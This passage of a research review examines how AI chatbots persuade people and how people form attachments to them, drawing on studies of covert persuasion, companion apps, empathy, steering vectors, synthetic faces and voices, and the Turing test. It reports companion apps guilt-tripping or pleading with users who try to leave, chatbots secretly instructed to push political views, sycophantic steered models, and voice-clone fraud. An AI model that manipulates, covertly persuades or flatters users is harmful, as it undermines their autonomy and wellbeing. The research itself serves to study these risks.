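To separate the two accounts, an experiment would have to vary the number and the quality of claims independently. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes an early experiment by Petty and Cacioppo that varied the number of arguments in a message. People who relied on mental shortcuts agreed more with the message when it contained nine arguments than when it contained three. Wood and colleagues expected the quality of the arguments to matter little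 to these people, because they would have to examine an argument closely to notice that it was weak.

A version for chatbots might have one model argue the same position with 4, 12 or 36 claims. For half the participants, every claim would add independent evidence. For the rest, all but the first four would be restatements or trivia that a separate panel, given plenty of time, had judged to add nothing. Neutral text would keep the messages equally long, and the delays would be the same. If the number of claims works as a cue, 36 claims should persuade about equally well whether or not most of them are padding. If people weigh the evidence, the padded version should do no better than its 4 good claims alone. Repeating the test with participants in a hurry would show whether people rely on the number of claims when they lack time to weigh the evidence.

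Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the possibility that a longer list of claims is more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person. If so, most claims would not affect most people. Researchers could check this roughly by asking participants which claim changed their minds. They could also test that claim alone in a new conversation with a similar person.

Until someone runs such an experiment, the information account is safer because it assumes only ordinary learning. The right remedy depends on which account is correct. Making claims accurate would help people who weigh evidence, but a long list of accurate claims chosen from only one side could still mislead people who respond to sheer quantity. Under either account, friendliness and a human-like manner play little part, at least in changing political attitudes.

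### Vigilance towards persuaders

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people are hard to persuade. His work builds on *Epistemic Vigilance*, a 2010 paper by Dan Sperber and colleagues, who proposed that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation because they depend so heavily on what others tell them. The simplest mechanism is plausibility checking. As *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* explains, the more a message conflicts with what someone already believes, the more likely they are to reject it. Mercier argues that people would have stopped listening to one another if listening had not usually benefited them, so he rejects the idea that listeners began gullible and acquired their defences in an arms race with deceivers.

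Vigilance also requires accepting good information. According to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, people tend to give advice less weight than it deserves, and either trust in the adviser or a good argument can overcome this. So when an AI changes people's minds by argument, their vigilance has not necessarily failed. Whether it has depends on how well they can tell good arguments from bad ones.

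People seem to judge an AI persuader better when they have some knowledge of their own. In the quiz that Liu and colleagues ran, Claude started about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost about one point with each question. The decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. After participants had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate at which they went along with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no detectable difference. These participants could rely on their own knowledge, but people often lack that knowledge when a chatbot quotes an unfamiliar figure about housing or immigration.

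People are also harder to persuade when they know the persuader's purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points when they saw no notice and by 13.1 points when a prominent label identified it as AI. It moved them by only 6.3 points when they saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included hiding its aim of persuading them. The label alone gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

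This partly answers the worry that correction does not work on responses to AI, because people did correct for a motive once they knew about it. The remaining 6.3 points may reflect a failure of vigilance, or good arguments that deserved some weight even from a biased source. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people might get used to such notices, and that a notice depends on the honesty of whoever writes it.

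People may report opinions that they don't hold deeply. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier notes that people who say the CIA carried out the September 11 attacks do not seem afraid that it will kill them for saying so. By contrast, an employee who has seen the boss shredding documents tends to keep quiet. A ten-point change on a survey scale may be similarly shallow. The petitions and donations show that AI can also affect what people do, though only in low-stakes decisions.

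### Persuasion in everyday use

All these experiments paid people to have a conversation about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead built a general-purpose chatbot and paid American voters to use it regularly for their own purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of the users into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of these users had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

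Eight weeks of covert argument changed the share of people on the chatbot's side by about 1 percentage point, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. One open conversation changed it by 21 points. These are changes in the share of people, so they are not directly comparable with the average shifts on a 100-point scale that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. On the three-question measure that Velez and colleagues used for their main result, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36.

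One reason for the gap was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Politics is uncommon in ordinary use too. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026.

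Lack of exposure does not fully explain the results. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but their views changed no more. The covert remarks contained a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If persuasion depends on the amount of information, such short remarks should have little effect.

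By the end of the eight weeks, participants had been using the chatbot for three months, and their trust in it had grown in the first month. The open conversation was with an unfamiliar chatbot inside a survey, so a full argument from an unfamiliar chatbot had about ten times the effect of hints from a familiar one. People who had trusted the assistant before the covert phase changed their views slightly more than those who had not, but the difference could easily be chance. Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

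This experiment probably comes closest to measuring what a company could achieve by quietly changing a chatbot's instructions. A company could make the chatbot push harder or cover more subjects, but the change would be more likely to be discovered. The result is weaker evidence about a system that people deliberately ask for advice, because those people would be starting the persuasive conversation themselves.

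The human side of the comparison has its own limits. Hackenburg and colleagues prevented persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply, which helped keep out AI-written messages but slowed people down. Talking aloud would remove much of the handicap of typing. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, whereas much real persuasion comes from a friend or a family doctor. An AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might still be less persuasive than someone the listener has known for years. Equally, an AI companion that its user has grown attached to might have an influence that none of these chatbots had.

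## Whether AI company is more appealing than human company

Psychologists look for four signs of attachment to a parent, partner or close friend. An attached person tries to stay close to the other, feels distress at separation, turns to them for comfort under stress, and draws enough security from the relationship to engage with the rest of life. In a May 2026 working paper, Julian De Freitas argues that users show all four signs towards AI companions. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises his evidence, which includes a study of 14 Replika users who had made the chatbot part of their lunch breaks or bedtime routines.

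De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they offer instant replies, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection, a combination few people can match. Unlike a child's blanket or a fan's favorite singer, they also answer the person attached to them. He claims only that companions "arguably exceed human partners in certain respects", not that they are better company overall. He also doesn't regard the attachment as harmful in itself. Reliable support can help people, and he expects trouble mainly when a companion responds inconsistently, for example after an abrupt update.

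He also thinks companions draw on the human tendency to look after others. Many present themselves as having feelings and a life of their own, so users may come to feel responsible for them. On this account, a companion appears both to care for its user and to need care.

De Freitas's most direct comparison between AI companions and people is a survey in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). The survey asked 101 Replika users about eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member and Replika. Users rated how far they could count on each one, how satisfied they were with the relationship, and how close it was. They rated closeness by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. On all three measures, they rated Replika above a close friend and below only a close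 family member.

This result isn't a fair comparison between AI and human company. De Freitas and colleagues recruited the users from Reddit forums about Replika, which people who had tried the app and disliked it were unlikely to read. The participants felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to the apps and brands they used, which suggests that many had little human company to compare with Replika. Tinbergen's isolated animals would court a keeper's hand for a similar reason. According to the HBS AI Institute, users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

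### What companions do when users say goodbye

People may spend time with an AI companion partly because it makes leaving awkward, so time spent may be no better evidence of its appeal than a survey. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers judged which replies were emotionally manipulative.

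On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. About a third of these replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Another 13% described the companion holding the user back, sometimes by force. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation. It gave no manipulative replies, so a companion app doesn't have to pressure its users to stay. The test recorded only what the apps wrote, so it doesn't show whether the other companies designed this behaviour or their models learned it from fiction and role-play.

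De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In their experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
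| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary farewell, but none did so by making it more enjoyable. People stayed for the "one more thing" out of curiosity. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three-quarters the user repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, as if to avoid hurting Jessie's feelings. Others were less polite, and one answered the plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

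The experiment gives little support to the idea that people stay to look after a companion. Of the five messages, the plea for care was followed by the shortest stay, and guilt explained none of the effect. However, participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to depend on a closer relationship. The risk may be greater over months. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review by relationship researchers, describes companions that seem to depend on the user returning every day, and warns that users may come to feel obliged to look after them.

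Time spent in an app is weak evidence of a supernormal stimulus, because people may stay longer than they planned when a conversation is hard to leave, even if they don't find it especially appealing.

### Comparisons of empathy

A fairer comparison gives a person and an AI the same task. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared sympathetic replies to short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, which the researchers had written. GPT-4 wrote half of the replies. In two experiments the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online volunteers, and in two others they came from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. In total, 556 participants rated how compassionate the replies were and chose the better of each pair.

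Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate in all four experiments and also preferred them, even when labels showed which replies came from a machine. The AI's advantage on this task also held against people with relevant training.

Some features of the design probably made the advantage look larger. Participants saw the two replies together, and Ross-Smith's work with chicks showed how much a side-by-side choice can exaggerate a moderate preference. Crisis-line volunteers normally help people by talking and listening on the phone, so a single written paragraph gives them little chance to use their skills. Most importantly, the participants were judging replies to someone else's troubles, and a reader can admire a reply without being comforted by it.

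Comparisons with doctors have similar problems. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review covering eight studies of empathy, found that AI replies to patients usually scored at least as well as doctors' replies. In the best-known study, clinicians rated answers to questions from an online forum without knowing who had written them. They judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to be empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' answers. But doctors who answer strangers on a forum may aim only to be quick and correct, and their answers were much shorter. A patient might get far more sympathy from the same doctors in a consulting room.

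When people judge support they received themselves, the label matters more. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by other researchers in which people rated how heard a reply made them feel. Overall, AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply. When the labels were accurate, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

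### Closeness after a conversation

Feeling heard falls far short of feeling close to someone. Psychologists can make strangers feel close with the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two people take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran a 15-minute text version with 492 German university students. Each student answered questions and read a partner's supposedly live answers, all of which the researchers had prepared beforehand. Some came from real students in a laboratory, and others from PaLM 2, a Google language model that had invented six students and answered as them.

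When participants believed that their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI after a personal conversation than to the real students, probably because the AI revealed more about itself. The researchers had predicted the opposite, especially for emotional subjects. Participants who were told that their partner was an AI felt less close to it, but still felt some closeness, and they wrote shorter answers.

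PaLM 2's self-disclosure is a good candidate for an exaggerated social cue. People take a risk when they tell a stranger about a painful memory, so doing so is a sign of trust, and the listener tends to trust them in return. PaLM 2 had no memories and risked nothing, so it could disclose as much as the question allowed. Participants responded to its invented disclosures much as they would have responded to real ones.

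However, the AI outdid the human partners only when participants thought it was a person, whereas a gull chick pecks at a red rod without any false belief about who made it. This also suggests that labelling an AI can be an effective correction. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, the label gave people information they had lacked. A label did not reduce persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but participants there already knew they were talking to an AI.

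The students' and the AI's answers were all prepared in advance, so neither could respond to what participants wrote or show that they were good listeners. PaLM 2 is also far behind current models. Kleinert and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people can feel close to a machine they take for a person, but weaker evidence about how today's AI companions compare with friends.

### How many people use AI for company

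Most people who turn to AI for company do not use a companion app. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults whose ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds matched the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% of this use, while only 5% used a product designed for companionship. These figures may be somewhat high for the whole population, because the participants came from a website for paid research and heavy users of AI were much more likely to have sought company from AI.

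Many people start using AI for companionship without having planned to. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes users who start with practical tasks and begin using the same chatbot for emotional support within a few days. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual picture of a lonely person deliberately seeking comfort from a dedicated app.

General-purpose models have also become more sociable. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour: showing personality and feeling, disclosing things about themselves, and signalling interest in a bond with the user. Each model answered 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year.

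### Adjusting how much a model seeks a relationship

To measure the effects of this behaviour, Kirk and colleagues needed to vary it within a single model. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers collected about 16,000 examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. From these they trained a steering vector, another list of numbers that they could add to the activations at one layer of the model, Llama 3.1 70B:

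new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

A positive multiplier λ makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and zero leaves the model unchanged. Simulated users also found the steering hard to undo. When they asked for a change of manner, models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, even at an extreme value of λ.

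The 2,028 adults in the main study talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a subject (personal and emotional matters or British policy), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 adults had one session and answered further questions about a month later.

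On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions an average of 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but not more helpful. The appeal peaked at a dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1. Attachment, seeing the AI as a friend, and wanting AI companionship in future also peaked at 0.5. The median model released in 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, so if the trend continued, ordinary chatbots were moving towards the most appealing level.

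The effect fell after 0.5, which is evidence that relationship-seeking is not a simple supernormal stimulus, since the highest dose should then have had the strongest effect. Kirk and colleagues compare the fall to the uncanny valley. The result could still fit peak shift, in which the strongest response comes a little beyond the natural range. That depends on where an ordinary friendly person would fall on the scale, which the trial can't show because it had no human partners. A score of 0.2 would mean that people preferred a partner slightly more forward than a human, while a score of 0.7 would mean that they preferred a more reserved one.

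Raising the dose also changed several cues at once. The model expressed more emotion, became more sycophantic, and claimed more experiences of its own, which users knew it could not have had. They may have disliked these false claims rather than the extra attention. A trial that increased only the model's patience, or only its interest in the user, might not show a peak.

The advantage of relationship-seeking models also shrank with time. In the first session they were 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. People tired of the sociable versions about as fast as they warmed to the reserved ones. Ten Cate's gull chicks likewise lost interest in a red patch they saw too often. This matters for how companies train models, because people usually compare answers in a single short session, when a sociable manner is most attractive.

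### Wanting without liking

People grew sadder about finishing their conversations with the AI even as they enjoyed them less. Each week they rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This measure of separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions of the AI. It was about 6 points higher among people who talked to relationship-seeking versions, and rose slightly faster for them. Meanwhile, people came to feel less understood by the AI. By the end, those who had talked to relationship-seeking versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

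Research on addiction distinguishes liking from wanting, since a person can keep craving a drug they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues used this distinction to sort participants by how their ratings changed over the month, with separation distress as the measure of wanting.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

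The 23% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less are weak evidence of a distinct group on the way to dependence. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the two were independent. The 23% also includes people who had talked to the coldest versions of the AI. The random assignment gives better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for about every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects.

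Some of the rise in distress may be due to the study ending, since most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People can be sad when a television series or an evening class ends without depending on it. But the study ended the same way for everyone, so its ending alone can't explain why distress was higher among participants with relationship-seeking models.

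Kirk and colleagues also looked for behavioural signs of attachment. At the end of the study, participants could finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did say goodbye. The odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, which suggests the goodbyes were more than ordinary politeness. But people who had talked to relationship-avoiding versions said goodbye about as often, on average, as those who had talked to relationship-seeking ones, so some of the bond may come from regular contact rather than the model's manner.

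### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers disagree about whether intensive chatbot use is an addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose that psychiatrists consider it a possible behavioural addiction, a category that includes compulsive gambling. They are particularly concerned about people vulnerable to psychosis. Others doubt that the evidence supports such a diagnosis. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Some researchers have instead adapted criteria from work on gaming, social media and other internet use.

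Addiction criteria can be misleading when the activity is a relationship. They typically include salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person needs more of it) and withdrawal (the person feels bad without it). Someone who thinks about an AI companion all day, wants more time with it and misses it during an outage might meet all three, but so might someone who has just fallen in love. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who thought more highly of the relationship also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal. This could mean that good relationships with a chatbot are addictive, or only that people miss a relationship they value.

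To show addiction, researchers would need evidence that people keep using a companion despite clear harm and repeated attempts to stop. Kirk and colleagues do not claim to have found such evidence. They think heavy use is more likely to crowd out sleep, exercise or friends, as smartphones can.

The evidence for attachment in the full sense is also incomplete. The trial measured distress at separation and, roughly, whether people wanted to bring their problems to the AI. It did not measure whether the AI made them secure enough to manage better in the rest of their lives, which most clearly distinguishes attachment from fondness or habit. Someone who asks a chatbot every day about emails, recipes and a difficult sister may just be handing over small tasks. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a month of short conversations can make some people miss an AI, and that a moderately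 sociable manner makes this more likely.

### Whether AI company does people good

A response to a supernormal stimulus should also fail to bring the benefit of the natural response. Over months and years, time with friends generally makes people happier and less lonely. Kirk and colleagues' participants felt slightly better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this effect faded over the month. By the end, the relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects. Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

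This is the trial result that best fits the idea of a supernormal stimulus, since people wanted more of something that did them no measurable good. But ten minutes a day is not much company, and many of the participants may not have been lonely. Their scores might not have changed if they had spent the same ten minutes messaging a friendly stranger, either. De Freitas and colleagues also cite some evidence of a benefit from their own earlier research, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness because people felt heard.

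Studies of people who already use AI companions cover much heavier use, though they can't easily separate cause from effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the 237 users who shared their chat histories, nearly all had at least one conversation that involved companionship.

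Users who came mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users. The gap was about as large as the one between single participants and the rest. It was wider among people who used the app intensively or confided in it more, but only when the researchers relied on users' stated main reason for using it. Greater overall use of the app, however, was associated with higher wellbeing in the survey data. People's reasons for using a chatbot may therefore matter more than the total time they spend with it.

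People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from the app. If the app made up for a lack of human company, the link between having few close ties and low wellbeing should have been weaker among companionship users. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this, and their data make a sizeable difference unlikely. This is evidence against the idea that AI companions can make up for a lack of friends. It doesn't show that they make people lonelier, because unhappy people may be more likely to seek them out. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) implies causation more strongly than the survey justifies.

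*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and later used them more for companionship and confided in them more. Earlier use did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, once the researchers controlled for initial wellbeing and later chatbot use. But people who were still heavily involved with chatbots at the end of the year spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

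Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that companions displace human company. That is plausible, but the later chatbot use, the time spent with people and the final wellbeing scores all came from the same survey. People who moved to a new city during the year, lost touch with their friends and then began talking to a chatbot every evening would produce the same pattern. More than 60% of the original users did not take part in the follow-up, and they may have fared differently.

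PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study whose researchers concluded that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and that using them may then make loneliness worse. In one of their analyses, however, people who increased their chatbot use did not later feel less socially connected, and the researchers advised against drawing strong conclusions.

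## What a voice, a face or a body adds

Most of the experiments on persuasion and companionship used typed conversation. A voice, a face or a physical body adds social cues, and each could affect whether a system seems human, whether people trust it, and what they do. Any of these effects can occur without the others.

### Faces

Faces are the best-known case in which people judge an artificial cue to be more human than the real thing. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, showed 315 people a mixture of photographs and synthetic faces, one at a time. The synthetic faces came from a generative adversarial network, which trains one program to produce images until a second program can no longer tell them from photographs. Participants correctly identified faces as real or synthetic 48.2% of the time, about the same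 as guessing. Another 219 people learned about common flaws in synthetic faces and got feedback after every answer, but reached only 59.0%.

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, reanalysed these data and found that the average hid a difference by race. People judged synthetic White faces to be human 70% of the time and photographs of White people 52% of the time. There was no such gap for other faces, probably because about 69% of the faces used to train the network were White. Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new participants and found the effect again. Participants who made the most mistakes about synthetic faces also tended to be the most confident.

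To find out why, Miller and colleagues asked 610 other people to rate the same faces on 14 qualities, without telling them that some were synthetic. The synthetic faces were rated as better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the photographs. People in the first experiment had taken these qualities as signs of a real person, but in this set they were signs of a synthetic one. The synthetic faces were also rated as more attractive, which people correctly treated as suspicious, but not enough to make up for their other errors. A computer model that used only the 14 ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly, so people could see the differences but misinterpreted them.

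This partly resembles the gull experiments, since people relied on a few features and the artificial version had more of them. But the synthetic faces were unusually average, whereas the rod exaggerated features of a parent's bill. The responses also differ, because a chick that pecks harder at a rod is begging or feeding, while these participants were only guessing where a picture came from.

The effect may also depend on how the faces were made. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, used synthetic faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. Their 172 participants judged the photographs real far more often than the synthetic faces. Firefly may simply make less convincing faces, but the study also showed participants labelled examples first and used faces from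 four ethnic groups, whereas Miller and colleagues had found the effect only for White faces. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found that AI pictures could pass as photographs even when people knew the face. The evidence that synthetic faces can match real ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that they seem more real.

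### Voices

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in voices. The researchers used ElevenLabs software to make two kinds of artificial voice. Clones copied particular speakers from about four minutes of recordings, while generic voices copied nobody in particular. British listeners heard each voice read one sentence and decided whether it was human. They judged clones to be human about as often as real speakers, and generic voices much less often.

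The listeners' judgements depended heavily on what else they heard. They called the same human recordings human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic, but 62% when the others were clones. Lavan and colleagues point out that something similar may have happened with faces in the study by Miller and colleagues. People there called real photographs human only about half the time, perhaps because convincing fakes had made them suspicious of everything. Lavan and colleagues had also removed breaths and hesitations from the human recordings, which may have made the voices sound less human.

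A voice clone can do particular harm because it imitates someone the listener may already trust. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people took a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. A father who sends money when a voice like his daughter's asks for help is responding as he would to her. The clone works as a forgery, so it doesn't have to draw a stronger response than she would.

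Sounding human is harder for a machine in conversation than when reading one sentence. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded people talking with nine voice systems from 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was human. None came close to passing as human. The systems kept track of what people said almost as well as humans did, but their rhythm was too regular, they put little stress on important words, and they rarely hesitated or said "um". Listeners who knew more about AI were better at spotting it. Newer systems may do better, since voice products released in 2026 can listen while they speak and handle interruptions.

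| Artificial version | Experiment | Artificial version judged human | Real version judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| White faces, adversarial network | Miller and colleagues | 66% | 51% |
| Faces from four ethnic groups, diffusion model | Ivory and colleagues | 43% | 74% |
| Cloned voices, one sentence | Lavan and colleagues, second experiment | 70% | 72% |
| Cloned voices, one sentence | Ivory and colleagues | 49% | 56% |
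| Generic voices, one sentence | Lavan and colleagues, second experiment | 39% | 72% |
| Voice systems in conversation | Li and colleagues | 7–31% | 70–87% |

A voice can also sound trustworthy without sounding convincingly human. Before Lavan and colleagues revealed that some of the voices were artificial, they asked listeners to rate each one's trustworthiness on a 100-point scale. Generic voices averaged 57.9 and human voices 53.8, although the same listeners later identified most of the generic voices as AI. Clones had no clear advantage in trustworthiness. In a further experiment by Nightingale and Farid, people also rated synthetic faces as more trustworthy than real ones.

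These ratings are weak evidence that a pleasant voice or face leads people to trust a system too much. The listeners heard strangers read a sentence about rainbows and had nothing to gain or lose by trusting them. They might have ignored a four-point difference in how a voice sounded if the speaker had been giving them mortgage advice.

### The Turing test

In Alan Turing's imitation game, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 five-minute games with 284 students and online volunteers. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games.

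GPT-4.5 did this well only when prompted to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When it had no persona, judges picked it as the human 36% of the time, compared with 23% for Weizenbaum's ELIZA and 21% for GPT-4o without a persona.

Judges mostly made small talk, and explained their choices by the other party's style and the flow of the conversation more often than by what the other party knew. Some correctly picked the person because that person didn't know something an AI would have known. GPT-4.5 therefore seemed human by acting quite unlike a typical assistant, which is attentive, knowledgeable and eager to help. Designers who want people to rely on a chatbot may have little reason to make it shy and have it talk in slang.

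Later tests have not shown newer models to be still more convincing than people. In the Finnish-language Turing test described in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges gave the right final answer in 17 of 36 games and the wrong one in 16, with three undecided, so the machine passed but did not beat the human players. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a model. People found GPT-5's answers harder to tell from human ones than GPT-4's, but still did better than chance. A statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors could tell GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, so people missed detectable differences, as they had with the faces.

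All these tests measure how well a machine can pass for a person when people don't know which is which. That matters more for fraud and fake social media accounts than for someone who opens a chatbot app knowing it is a machine. A human-sounding voice would have to affect that person despite what they know.

### A month of talking aloud

The trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI gives better evidence about voice in ordinary use, because its participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and asked them all to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. Some of this difference may be because listening to an answer takes longer than reading it.

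The extra time had little detectable effect on people's social lives. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) summarises the result as no significant effect of voice or text on loneliness or on socialising with real people. An early version of Fang and colleagues' paper, from March 2025, reported small benefits of voice after adjusting for the time each person spent with the chatbot. The voice groups ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than the text group on a 1-to-4 scale, and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These advantages faded among heavy users.

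The adjustment makes those small benefits hard to interpret, because voice itself increased the time people spent. Suppose a text user and a voice user both spend six minutes a day with the chatbot, which is well above average for the text group but typical for the voice group. Heavy users tended to be lonelier, so the comparison could make voice look better even if it had no effect. Hamada and Gu warn more generally that adjusting for something the treatment has changed undoes the benefit of random assignment.

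The trial also didn't isolate the effect of a voice's sound. Fang and colleagues instructed the neutral version to be more professional and the engaging version to be more responsive and expressive, so the versions also differed in what they said. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

Fang and colleagues did not test whether people accepted more wrong answers when they heard them than when they read them. Hearing an answer could plausibly make people more likely to accept it, because a listener can't easily go back to a doubtful sentence or compare it with an earlier one. It could also make them less likely to, because a tidy page of headings and figures may impress people more than speech does.

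### Talking avatars

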